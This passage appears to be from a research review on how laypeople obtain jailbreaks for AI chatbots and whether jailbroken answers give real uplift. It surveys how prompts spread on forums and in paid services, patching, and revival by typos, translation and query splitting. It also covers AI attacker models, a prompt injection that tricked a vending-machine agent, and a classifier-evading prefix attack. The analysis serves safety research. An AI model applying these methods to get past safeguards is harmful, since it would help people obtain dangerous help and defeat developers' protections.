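Inie told Dolan that the exact wording of an attack is unlikely to work on different models and tends to become obsolete, while the underlying strategies last much longer. If so, understanding the strategies would be more useful to a hobbyist than collecting prompts. But Shen and colleagues' data show that wording could transfer quite well in 2023. Without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 5.3 percent of their questions about illegal activity, and Google's PaLM 2 answered 12.7 percent. With their selection of widely shared jailbreak prompts, those figures rose to averages of 51.7 and 49.3 percent. The prompts worked almost as well on PaLM 2 even though most had been written for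 ChatGPT.

Inie and colleagues define this kind of attack as non-malicious, but their recruitment method favoured that result. They approached the people who posted most in public discussions, asked them to suggest others, and interviewed those who agreed. Someone planning a crime would have had good reasons to decline. People with harmful motives can also read what harmless hobbyists post publicly.

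### Forums and chat servers

Copying a jailbreak prompt from a forum takes little effort. The user has to find a suitable post, paste the prompt and add a question, though some chat servers also require an invitation. WildChat contains exact copies of prompts posted online, which shows that people do this.

Shen and colleagues measured how prompts spread by grouping the jailbreaks in their collection into 131 families with similar wording. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families came from two accounts, appeared in two places and lasted 42 days. The larger families averaged 24 accounts, seven places and 208 days. The researchers suspect that people share and modify the prompts that work, and that most others disappear soon after being written.

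Jailbreaks generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-collection websites an average of 23 days later. The family that includes Do Anything Now appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later.

Some groups deliberately slowed this process. One family of prompts, which Shen and colleagues call Anarchy, took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Members had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, so that developers wouldn't find them.

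A few people did much of the work of updating jailbreaks. Most accounts shared only one jailbreak, but 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The most prolific account refined and shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly moved from attacking GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. People who copied its latest version got its owner's adaptations without having to make any themselves.

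A prompt's popularity only roughly indicated how well it worked. Shen and colleagues tested 129 prompts from the smaller families on GPT-3.5, and these succeeded 64.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 68.5 percent for prompts from the largest families. Sixteen of the 129 succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Users often discussed whether a prompt worked in the comments under its post, which presumably saved later readers some trial and error.

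Creo and colleagues' later, larger study doesn't measure how prompts move between platforms, so Shen and colleagues' figures are still useful as history but may be a poor guide to how fast prompts move now.

In December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the main public forum for jailbreaks, citing its rule against breaking the site or interfering with its normal use. The forum had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it in 2023 and, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025), more than 229,000 when it was banned. WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* describes a discussion there in which one user asked for a fake image of a woman in a bikini and another supplied it. Reddit removed those posts after WIRED asked about them, but didn't mention such images in its stated reason for the ban.

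Other gathering places have closed or tightened their rules. JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on how well prompts worked, stopped updating after May 2023. X changed its terms of service, effective January 2026, to prohibit jailbreaking meant to override safety controls. PiunikaWeb reports that many displaced Reddit users went to Discord and that some moved their prompts to decentralised platforms, which have no single owner who could remove them.

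The remaining activity is spread across several platforms. Open Measures, a company that tracks online threats, found that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram, according to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the research, added that people use X to advertise and as a gateway to the other platforms, though he called this a subjective interpretation.

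The closure of the Reddit forum probably makes it harder for casual users to come across a working prompt. It may also hinder model developers, who could read the forum too. If more jailbreaks are written on invitation-only servers, fewer people will see each one, but developers may take longer to learn about it.

### Paid tools and services

Some sellers provide a prompt for the buyer to paste. Others could hide the jailbreak inside a service, where the buyer types a question and the seller's software adds the jailbreak before sending both to a model. The buyer then only needs to know how to use an ordinary chatbot. If the service uses the seller's own accounts, the model's developer will ban the seller, not the buyer. A seller who wants repeat customers also has an incentive to repair the jailbreak when a patch breaks it, so buyers may not have to adapt it themselves.

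Shen and colleagues saw an early form of this on prompt-sharing websites in 2023. Users of sites such as FlowGPT had begun to package a jailbreak with a model and offer it as a service, which the older forums helped promote. From September 2023, websites supplied more than three-quarters of the new jailbreak prompts in the study's collection.

The evidence that people sell jailbreaks is better than the evidence that the jailbreaks work. In June 2026, ZeroFox's *Flash Report* described sales and discussions on Telegram and criminal forums. One forum user said that Telegram channels and automated accounts offered low-cost jailbreak prompts. A Telegram user claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all major models, including Claude Opus 4.8, but ZeroFox found no prices and doesn't report testing any of them.

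Another forum user claimed to have got past Claude Fable 5's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) within a day of the model's release. This person shared a complete jailbreak file with a demonstration and an explanation. Even if the claim was true, it wouldn't show that the attack got past Fable 5's classifiers. But it shows that strangers may be able to download a jailbreak file very soon after a model is released.

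The security company Bitsight also found a lot of unreliable material when it tracked jailbreak activity on forums, Telegram, code repositories and elsewhere from July 2025 to July 2026. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, writes that early copy-and-paste prompts often didn't work. Some prompts from 2023 still circulate, including one that a user of a criminal forum was advertising as a free ChatGPT jailbreak.

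A jailbreak's price is a weak sign of its quality. A seller can sell the same text to hundreds of people, so even a good jailbreak could be cheap. Each buyer can also resell or leak it, which pushes the price down further. But a cheap prompt advertised as working on every major model is suspect, because skilled people need a long time to break the best-guarded systems. A layperson may be unable to tell a good offer from a fraudulent one before paying.

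Bitsight's researchers also saw users moving from fixed prompts to tools that disguise requests, retry after a refusal and test several models. These tools resemble researchers' automated attacks that need only ordinary queries, although Stevens doesn't say where the ideas came from.

ZeroFox, Bitsight and Open Measures provide threat intelligence, so they benefit when companies worry about criminals. Their descriptions of individual offers are reasonable evidence that a market exists, but they don't show how many people buy jailbreaks or how often those jailbreaks work.

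### Open-weight models without safeguards

One skilled person can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing and upload the result, and everyone else can then use it without a jailbreak. Running it at home takes some technical knowledge and a powerful enough computer, but a website that hosts the model can remove both requirements, usually for a fee.

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) explain in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that developers of closed models usually rely on external defences such as filters, whereas open-weight models depend mainly on safeguards built in during training. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies (2025) said that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

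FAR.AI's page on the researcher Brendan Murphy summarises work on fine-tuning attacks, in which an attacker trains a model further so that it no longer refuses. It advises companies and policymakers to treat releasing any model that users can fine-tune as releasing an "evil twin" that is just as capable and will help with anything. The warning also covers closed models that customers can fine-tune through the developer's service, but there the developer can still withdraw the modified model or ban the customer.

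Blue41, a blog from the Belgian university KU Leuven, argues that attackers will probably prefer modified models to jailbreak prompts, because a prompt may need constant changes as defences improve, while a model only has to be modified once. This argument is strong when an open-weight model can do the job, but weaker when only a closed model is capable enough, because removing another model's safeguards won't give it knowledge or skills it lacks.

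The hacker in Talos's logs clearly took this route, giving up on persuading one model and switching to an uncensored one. Many other users may never appear in such evidence, because when someone runs a model on their own computer, no developer sees the requests and there is no account to ban.

Some open-weight models have had few safeguards to remove. Shen and colleagues tested Dolly, a small model that Databricks released in 2023 without the human-feedback training that other developers used. Dolly answered 85.7 percent of the forbidden questions when asked directly and 87.0 percent with a jailbreak. An expert's prompt therefore barely helped a Dolly user get more answers, although such a small model probably gave little useful help with anything difficult.

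### How developers end a jailbreak's working life

A jailbreak's working life starts when it becomes available to others and ends when it stops working. For a hosted model, that usually happens when the developer learns of the attack and patches the model or its classifiers.

Shen and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-3.5 on the same 390 forbidden questions, using jailbreak prompts from the 11 largest families. Their results illustrate a successful patch.

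| Version of GPT-3.5 | Answered without a jailbreak | Answered with an average jailbreak | Answered with the best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

Very little changed between March and June. By November, GPT-3.5 was no stricter about the forbidden questions, but it was much less likely to answer them with an average jailbreak attached than without one. When Shen and colleagues attached some of the failed jailbreaks to harmless questions, such as what one plus one is, the model still refused. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreaks.

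The original Do Anything Now prompt had appeared about ten months before the November version. OpenAI therefore took at most roughly ten months to respond, since it may have blocked some prompts in ChatGPT earlier. Developers rarely publish how long their patches take. Clymer and colleagues assumed that a hypothetical developer following good practice would have a 24-hour cycle.

A patch also makes it harder to find a working prompt. Before the November update, 50 of the 129 prompts from the smaller families succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on GPT-3.5. Afterwards, only three did. Somebody trying the 129 prompts in random order would have needed two or three attempts on average to find one that worked that well before the update, and about 33 after it. Recent comments and votes would shorten the search, but a layperson who picked an old list of prompts could easily conclude that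 jailbreaks no longer worked.

Two of the three surviving prompts came from Discord. That is too few to show that private prompts last longer, but there is good reason to expect it, because developers can patch a specific attack only once they know about it, and public prompts are easier to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak after learning of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. When researchers can't report a jailbreak, developers may not start on a patch until most of its working life has passed.

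A simple calculation shows how secrecy, popularity and patching speed interact. Suppose that each use of a jailbreak has the same independent chance *d* of alerting the developer. On average, the developer will find out after 1/*d* uses. If people are then using the jailbreak *n* times a day and the patch takes *T* days, the expected number of uses before it stops working is about

1/*d* + *nT*.

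If *d* is 1 in 200 and people use the jailbreak 50 times a day, it gets about 250 uses if the developer takes one day to patch it and about 1,700 if the patch takes 30 days. A private group that uses it only twice a day will take about 100 days to alert the developer, but even if the patch then takes 30 days, the total is only about 260 uses. The private jailbreak therefore lasts much longer than a popular one patched in a day, but gets only slightly more use. The calculation assumes that nobody warns the developer and that private users are no better than others at avoiding detection, so real numbers could differ greatly. It suggests that patching speed matters most for popular jailbreaks.

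### Why small changes can revive an attack

Shen and colleagues also tried to revive the prompts that GPT-3.5's November safeguard had blocked. They reworded the prompts with a language model, translated them into Chinese and back, or added random typing errors. The best original prompt succeeded 47.7 percent of the time. The best rate rose to 51.7 percent with typing errors in 1 percent of the words, and to 85.7 percent with errors in 10 percent.

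These changes require almost no skill. A free tool can translate or reword a prompt, and anyone can misspell a few words. Yu and colleagues found that removing certain instructions from the AIM prompt made it much less effective, but typing errors leave those instructions in place. GPT-3.5 could apparently still follow the misspelled text even when the safeguard no longer detected it.

However, rewording restored only part of most prompts' effectiveness. The highest average success rate after rewording was 38.8 percent, compared with 67.1 percent for the June version. Shen and colleagues report that attackers typically needed fewer than ten attempts to beat the success rate after the patch, not to restore the old one. They also ran their tests without any risk of a ban.

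Rewording a prompt helps less against a classifier that checks the model's answer, because the answer may look just as harmful however the prompt is worded. Output filters were weak in 2023. OpenAI's moderation tool reduced the average jailbreak success rate by only 9.1 percentage points in Shen and colleagues' tests, while Anthropic's later classifiers blocked far more.

Some attacks are harder to block because they look like legitimate work. After the dispute over Claude Fable 5, the software developer Willison (2026) quoted an assessment that the Amazon researchers' prompts had worked because they were defensive requests, the kind people use to find and fix bugs. On that view, no developer could remove the capability without making the model worse at security work. Anthropic claims that its new classifier blocks nearly all such attempts, and the two claims could both be true if the classifier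 also blocks some useful requests. By contrast, blocking the text of Do Anything Now has almost no effect on ordinary users.

A jailbreak may also keep working after a model is replaced with a more capable one. Davies reports that capability is only weakly correlated with resistance to jailbreaks, with an R² of 0.097, so it accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the improvement in some systems to investment in safeguards. That investment is uneven across subjects. The institute estimates that breaking safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a copied jailbreak may stop working for biology long before it stops working for fraud.

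### How far the comparison with software exploits holds

Software flaws are often exploited more widely once they are public. In 2012, Bilge and Dumitras compared attacks on real computers before and after flaws were disclosed, and found that attacks increased greatly after disclosure. Similarly, when a private jailbreak moves from a Discord server to a public website, many more people can use it without having to discover it themselves.

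The developer of a hosted model can normally patch it for every user at once, whereas each machine's owner has to install a software patch. But developers sometimes keep older versions available to programmers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5. Anyone who could choose the March version could keep using prompts that the November version blocked.

A software patch can often remove the specific error that made an attack possible, and rewriting the exploit won't bring that error back. But a jailbreak patch usually trains a model or classifier to recognise a type of input, and nobody can list every input it will miss. A software patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes, because attackers can compare the program before and after the change. Users of a hosted model can only send more prompts and see which ones it refuses.

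Downloaded models are harder to fix than ordinary software because the owner of a vulnerable computer usually wants the patch, while someone who chose a model for its lack of safeguards doesn't want them restored. The main limitation of a downloaded copy is that it doesn't gain the abilities of newer models unless somebody trains it further.

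## Can an AI system supply the missing expertise?

An AI model that can search for jailbreaks by itself could spare laypeople most of the work of finding them. They would still have to copy a program or a set of instructions for the attacking model, but they wouldn't need to know how to fix a prompt that a patch had blocked. If limits of human language and thought hold back users' attacks, as Creo and colleagues suggest, those limits wouldn't apply to attacks written by a machine.

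PAIR and similar attacks have worked partly like this since 2023. It is less clear how much expertise the person running such a system still needs.

### ChatGPT as a helper in 2024

The early evidence seems contradictory. In Yu and colleagues' user study, participants who used ChatGPT did not do significantly better than those who worked alone (p = 0.116). The researchers' automated system, however, later turned 729 of the study's 766 failed prompts (95 percent) into successful ones.

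ChatGPT refused when nine participants asked it to write a jailbreak outright. It did help with less obvious tasks, such as suggesting an excuse or rewording a draft, but many people could do those things themselves. Some participants in both groups got detailed answers, which earned the top score, so ChatGPT could not improve their best result. With only 46 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

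The automated system had two advantages over these participants. Yu and colleagues had already studied which parts of a jailbreak make it work, and they used that knowledge to design the changes the system made. The system could also make far more attempts, up to 100 per prompt, with a second model scoring the answers. The 37 prompts it couldn't make work were all short, simple requests that probably needed an additional trick, such as a fictional setting.

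One participant had a similar idea during the study and passed messages between a helper model and the target, but first had to disguise the task as a game to get the helper to take part.

### Reasoning models as attackers

Newer models need less human help. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem in notes before they reply, as attackers against nine target models. They gave each attacker 70 harmful requests and a general instruction to extract the answers from the target. For each request, the attacker planned and held a ten-turn conversation without further human input.

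The paper's headline success rate of 97 percent means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm score. Someone who used a single attacker against a single target could expect a lower rate, which would depend heavily on the target. At least one attacker succeeded on 90 percent of requests against DeepSeek-V3 and 61 percent against GPT-4o, but on only two of the 70 against Claude 4 Sonnet. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, no target gave an answer with the highest harm score to more than three.

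The attacking models also varied in effectiveness. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90 percent of requests, while Qwen3 235B did so on only 13 percent. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, and sometimes confused its role with the target's and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking has become inexpensive and open to non-experts. That is plausible for people who reuse their method, but the researchers had used extensive pretesting to refine the instruction they gave the attacking models. The instruction also suggested a range of persuasion tactics, and the models added little to them. The experiment therefore shows that a model can apply known tactics without supervision. It is weaker evidence that a layperson could have set up an equally good attacker from scratch.

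### The capability gap

An AI attacker's success depends heavily on how capable it is compared with its target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards from 22 open-weight models and had them attack 29 targets using four published methods, including PAIR and Crescendo. They measured capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

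More capable models were better attackers and, with a few exceptions, harder targets. To express this as a single relation, Panfilov and colleagues converted scores and success rates to log-odds:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The capability gap δ is the logit of the attacker's exam score minus the logit of the target's. For the median target, the success rate *S* of the best of the four methods followed

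logit(*S*) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

When attacker and target are equally capable, δ is zero and the formula gives a success rate of about 31 percent. If the attacker scores 62 percent on the exam, roughly the best in the study, and the target scores 82 percent, the predicted rate falls to 7 percent. If the scores are swapped, it rises to 73 percent. The attacker succeeds on a request if any of up to 25 attempts works.

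Because of this relation, a model that was hard to jailbreak at its release can become easier to jailbreak as better open-weight attackers appear, even if its safeguards stay the same. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise developers to retest deployed systems whenever somebody releases a much stronger open-weight model.

Panfilov and colleagues use the same relation to forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as target models surpass them in capability. They treat a human as an attacker who scores 89.8 percent on MMLU-Pro, but an exam score is a poor measure of how well a person jailbreaks. They also acknowledge that people carry lessons from one success to the next, whereas the attacks in the study started afresh for each request. If the forecast is right, though, a layperson's own ingenuity will matter less over time than the quality of the attacking model they can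 get.

A model's general capability only roughly predicts how well it attacks other models or resists attack. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted, probably because of how Meta trained them. Attackers' success was more closely related to their scores in social sciences such as psychology than in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that persuasiveness explains this, but a correlation can't prove it.

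### Training and experience

Specialised training can make up for limited general capability. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a survey first posted in 2024 and since updated, describes attacker models with only a billion parameters that learned to jailbreak much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their relation may not cover such attackers, but note that a model trained against one target often does poorly against newer ones.

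OpenAI has trained a more general attacker, GPT-Red, starting from GPT-5.5 and rewarding it for successful attacks on a varied group of models that were learning to resist at the same time (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). The paper's main results concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. On scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks against GPT-5.1 than human red-teamers had. After practising on a simulation, it also tricked an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office into cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents.

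These results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, and Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. A layperson couldn't reproduce the training, which took about as much computing as OpenAI uses for the later training of its main models. But they wouldn't need to if somebody leaked the finished attacker or released something similar.

A less resource-intensive approach is to give a program a record of attacks that have worked before. *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes JailExpert, which stores successful attacks from four published methods and chooses among them for each new request. It succeeded on an average of 90 percent of requests across seven older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, compared with 73 percent for the best earlier method. It also worked on models it had no record of attacking.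 Using only its record of attacks on GPT-4 Turbo, it succeeded on 99 percent of requests to a version of Llama 2.

JailExpert shows how a program could help a layperson adapt jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues have released the code, so a user could use four research teams' discoveries without reading their papers. But the program needs a supply of attacks that still work, and all seven of its target models are now at least two years old.

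### Results against 2026 models

Success rates are much lower against recent, well-defended models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used uncensored open-weight models to attack three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests on subjects ranging from insults and copyright to malware. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models rated it harmful.

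| Type of attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, which revises prompts after seeing the answers | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewrite, with no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

The last row counts six disguises separately for each request, which makes the fixed methods look slightly worse than they are. But even if all 80 of their successes against Opus 4.8 involved different requests, they would have succeeded on only 1 percent of requests. A layperson who copied one of these well-known templates would almost always fail, but one who copied the search program could expect to succeed on about one request in 12.

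Fable 5's lower rate under tree search is mostly due to how often it gave no reply. Among the attempts it answered, the search worked 9.7 percent of the time, close to the 10.1 percent for Opus 4.8. A missing reply is no more useful than a refusal to someone who wants harmful help. The comparison with Fable 5.1 is less certain because Franco used a newer model to attack it.

Success also varied by subject. Tree search worked on 11.4 percent of cybersecurity requests against Opus 4.8 but on about 1 percent against either Fable model. An average over thousands of requests on different subjects is therefore a poor guide to how often an AI attacker would get help with a particular crime.

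### Could a layperson run one?

In each of these studies, specialists chose the attack method, wrote or tested its instructions, connected the models and decided how to score the answers. Franco's statement that there was "no human expert in the loop" is true of the individual attacks but not of the system that produced them. Much of the specialists' work can be reused, however. Franco's toolkit and JailExpert are both open source, so a layperson would mainly need to install the software and get access to the models. None of these studies measured how many untrained people could do that.

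A commercial assistant might refuse to act as the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues removed the safeguards from their attacker models because models with safeguards typically refuse this work, and ChatGPT refused direct requests from Yu and colleagues' participants. But three of Hagendorff and colleagues' four attacker models usually acted as attackers with their ordinary safeguards in place, although DeepSeek-R1 sometimes stopped once it had obtained a harmful answer. Refusal is therefore an unreliable barrier, and somebody with an uncensored open-weight model doesn't face it.

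Uncensored attackers have a different problem. Someone who has one would mainly want to jailbreak a closed model for help that the attacker can't give, and a more capable target is usually harder to break. AI attackers are therefore least effective against the models their users would gain most from jailbreaking, though Franco's fairly small attackers still succeeded sometimes.

Cost is probably a smaller obstacle. Franco abandoned one set of attacks on Fable 5.1 because it was too expensive, but that test involved thousands of requests, and a person with a few questions would pay far less. Roughly half of the apparent successes in the tree search on the two Fable models came in its first round, so a long search would often be unnecessary.

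The number of questions matters more for success. These systems usually look for a separate attack on each request, not a universal jailbreak. At Franco's average rate for Opus 4.8, someone with eight questions could expect less than one answer on average. On DeepSeek-V3, at least one of Hagendorff and colleagues' four attackers succeeded on 90 percent of requests, so the same person could expect about seven answers but might have to try all four attackers. Real questions may be harder or easier than the ones in these tests.

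The tests also leave out some defences that a real attacker would meet. Franco did not model production filters or monitoring, which would reduce success further. Wang and colleagues did test filters and found that the choice mattered. On GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's moderation tool cut JailExpert's success rate only from 95.5 to 92.7 percent, but Llama Guard, a separate model from Meta that checks prompts and answers, cut it to 62.4 percent. Neither result shows how JailExpert would do against the newer classifiers that protect some models on subjects such as biological weapons.

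None of the studies reports testing its attackers against account bans. Sending many suspicious prompts makes a ban more likely, so attackers that need fewer queries reduce the risk. JailExpert needed only about three queries per request on GPT-4 Turbo, by Wang and colleagues' measure of efficiency.

### Developers can use the same attackers

Developers can run AI attackers before release, when failed attempts carry no risk of a ban, and can give these attackers more information than an outsider would have. GPT-Red, for example, could sometimes see the target model's full reasoning and the probabilities it assigned to each token.

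OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's attacks on the new model then succeeded less than 4 percent of the time in the competition scenarios. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from that competition. But depending on the test, it resisted between just over half and 89 percent of the hardest kinds of attack that OpenAI had kept out of its training.

Automated testing should therefore remove many of the jailbreaks that a layperson's AI attacker would otherwise find first, especially if the testing and the attacker use similar methods. It protects less against an attacker that was trained differently or that appears after the model's release, and it doesn't protect models whose developers don't use it.

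## Does a jailbroken answer help a layperson cause harm?

Getting past a model's safeguards only produces text, and a novice who wants to cause harm with that text needs it to be correct, complete and clear enough to follow. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much having an AI system increases a person's chance of causing harm. A jailbreak provides no uplift if the instructions it produces are useless, even if they sound confident.

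### What makes an answer harmful in untrained hands

In *Speak Easy*, Chan, Ri and colleagues (2025) tried to identify what makes an answer harmful when a layperson follows it. They considered whether the answer gives clear steps (actionability), gives relevant detail (informativeness), is coherent, and is concise. They took answers to ten harmful questions and had GPT-4 rewrite each in 16 versions, one for every combination of these four qualities. Twenty annotators then judged which qualities each version had and how harmful it was.

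Informativeness mattered most. In a regression that shrinks the weight of unimportant factors towards zero, it had a weight of 0.45 and actionability had 0.11, while coherence and conciseness had almost none. Chan and colleagues therefore built a measure called HarmScore from informativeness and actionability. A refusal scores 0, and any other answer scores

HarmScore = √(*A* × *I*),

where *A* is the answer's actionability and *I* its informativeness, each rated from 0 to 1 by a language model trained for the purpose. Because the two are multiplied, an answer needs both. One with an actionability of 0.9 and an informativeness of 0.1 scores 0.3, although the ordinary average would be 0.5.

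To check the measure, 27 graduate students labelled 360 answers as harmful or harmless. HarmScore's correlation with their labels was 0.726, about the same as that of GPT-4o's judgement of whether an attack had succeeded (0.723). HarmScore's correlation was highest for questions about chemicals (0.881) and lowest for misinformation (0.424), where the user usually wants a finished text, not instructions.

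HarmScore is best understood as a measure of how usable an answer looks, not of whether it is correct. Chan and colleagues state that they put the relevance of the information before its correctness, so a detailed procedure that fails can score as high as one that works. The annotators also read the answers without trying to act on them.

### Everyday questions, asked by software

Chan and colleagues then tested whether simple kinds of interaction could produce such answers. Their attack, also called Speak Easy, breaks a task into smaller questions and asks them in different languages, both of which ordinary users already do. The target model splits a harmful request into three innocent-looking questions, and a translation service puts each into six languages. A program then keeps the most actionable and informative answer to each question and joins the three answers.

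Across four sets of harmful requests, translating and splitting the requests raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 9.2 to 55.5 percent and its average HarmScore from 0.180 to 0.759. The success rate rose by 30.4 percentage points on Qwen2-72B and by 22.6 points on Llama 3.3, both open-weight models. Most of the effect seems to come from splitting. In one test, GPT-4o refused 81 percent of requests that were translated but left whole, and only 1.5 percent of those split into three.

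No untrained person took part in these attacks, because software did the user's part at every stage. Choosing well among the answers mattered little by Chan and colleagues' HarmScore, which fell only from 0.779 to 0.723 in one test when the program chose at random. But a real user would have to think of the method, collect 18 answers for each request, and break a technical task into the right questions. In the attacks, the target model did this last step with the help of examples that the researchers had written. All three models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to systems with newer classifiers.

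### The jailbreak tax

The correctness of jailbroken answers is hard to study directly, because few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work and nobody should test them. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Jailbreak Tax* by using harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and counted how many of the resulting answers were right.

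For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the model's own safeguards. They reworded school maths problems to involve subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking, which made the model refuse most of them. To check that the strange wording wasn't causing mistakes, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

Nikolić and colleagues define the jailbreak tax as

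(*B* − *J*) / *B*,

where *B* is the share of questions that the unrestricted model answers correctly, and *J* is the share it gets right among those it answers when jailbroken. Refusals don't count towards *J*, so the tax measures the quality of the answers separately from how often the attack works.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between jailbreaks. Filling the conversation with examples of compliance reduced accuracy only slightly, as did retraining the models to undo their refusals. PAIR, an automated rewriting attack, reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school maths by more than 90 percent, from 93.9 percent of problems solved to about 8 percent. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack got an answer more than 99 percent of the time, but jailbreaks reduced the model's accuracy by up to 26 percent.

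Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak worked and how good the answers were. A jailbreak that often works can therefore still produce many useless answers. In one example, a jailbroken model explained its reasoning in detail but made a mistake in an intermediate step and answered 7 kilograms instead of 20. Someone who couldn't do the sum would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

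### Newer models lose less

In Nikolić and colleagues' tests, larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy from jailbreaks as smaller ones. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a more recent paper that tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five sets of biology questions, found that the small model Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7 percent when it could think for as long as possible.

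Much of the difference comes from ciphers. Haiku 4.5 often failed to decode the question, while the larger models could decode it and still had enough capacity left to answer. Role-play and similar tricks reduced the performance of every model larger than Haiku by less than 10 percent on average.

The strongest attack in the study, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, was also one of the least damaging to the accuracy of the model's answers. The attack, which the AI Security Institute helped to develop, uses automated queries to find a string of text that stops the classifiers from flagging a question when placed before it. It got 92 to 100 percent of a small set of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's deployed classifiers and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2 percent. A layperson who received such a string could put it in front of any question until a patch blocked it.

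Longer jailbreaks tended to reduce accuracy more, with a correlation of 0.69 between the number of tokens a jailbreak added and the accuracy lost. Once the researchers had accounted for length, the improbability of the text, which is close to Burden and colleagues' measure of complexity, did not help predict the loss. An attack can therefore look very strange without making the answer less accurate.

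A layperson would probably lose more accuracy than these averages suggest. For each jailbreak and set of questions, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the highest score, which they could identify only because they had the correct answers. No single way of asking was best for more than a fifth of the jailbreaks. The averages also come from multiple-choice questions. In a preliminary test on a longer task that Opus 4.6 had to carry out by itself, a selection of the jailbreaks lowered its performance by an average of 40 percent.

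Even a small loss of accuracy can matter in a long procedure. If a model gets each step of an eight-step plan right 90 percent of the time, it will get all eight right about 43 percent of the time. If a jailbreak lowers its accuracy on each step by 7.7 percent, to about 83 percent, the chance of getting all eight right falls to about 23 percent. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the user catches none of them, but someone who knew the field would catch some.

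The researchers, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to assume that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse when arguing that the model is safe. This advice seems right for the most capable models, although the study covers only one company's models and most of its 28 jailbreaks don't get past current classifiers.

### Novices at a computer

Trials with people can show whether novices put a model's answers to use. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology to solve a range of problems on a computer. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several models from mid-2025. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

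Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 27.7 percent with models and 5.1 percent without them. Experts who had the internet and up to half an hour per question scored 22.2 percent.

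A score that beats the experts' on a test like this still includes many wrong answers. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, the leading model on the same virology test was right only 43.8 percent of the time when working alone. Zhang and colleagues' participants were bad at telling which answers to trust. Most tried to check the models' answers, but when participants with models said they were completely confident, they were right only about 45 percent of the time. On many tasks, participants with models did worse than the models alone.

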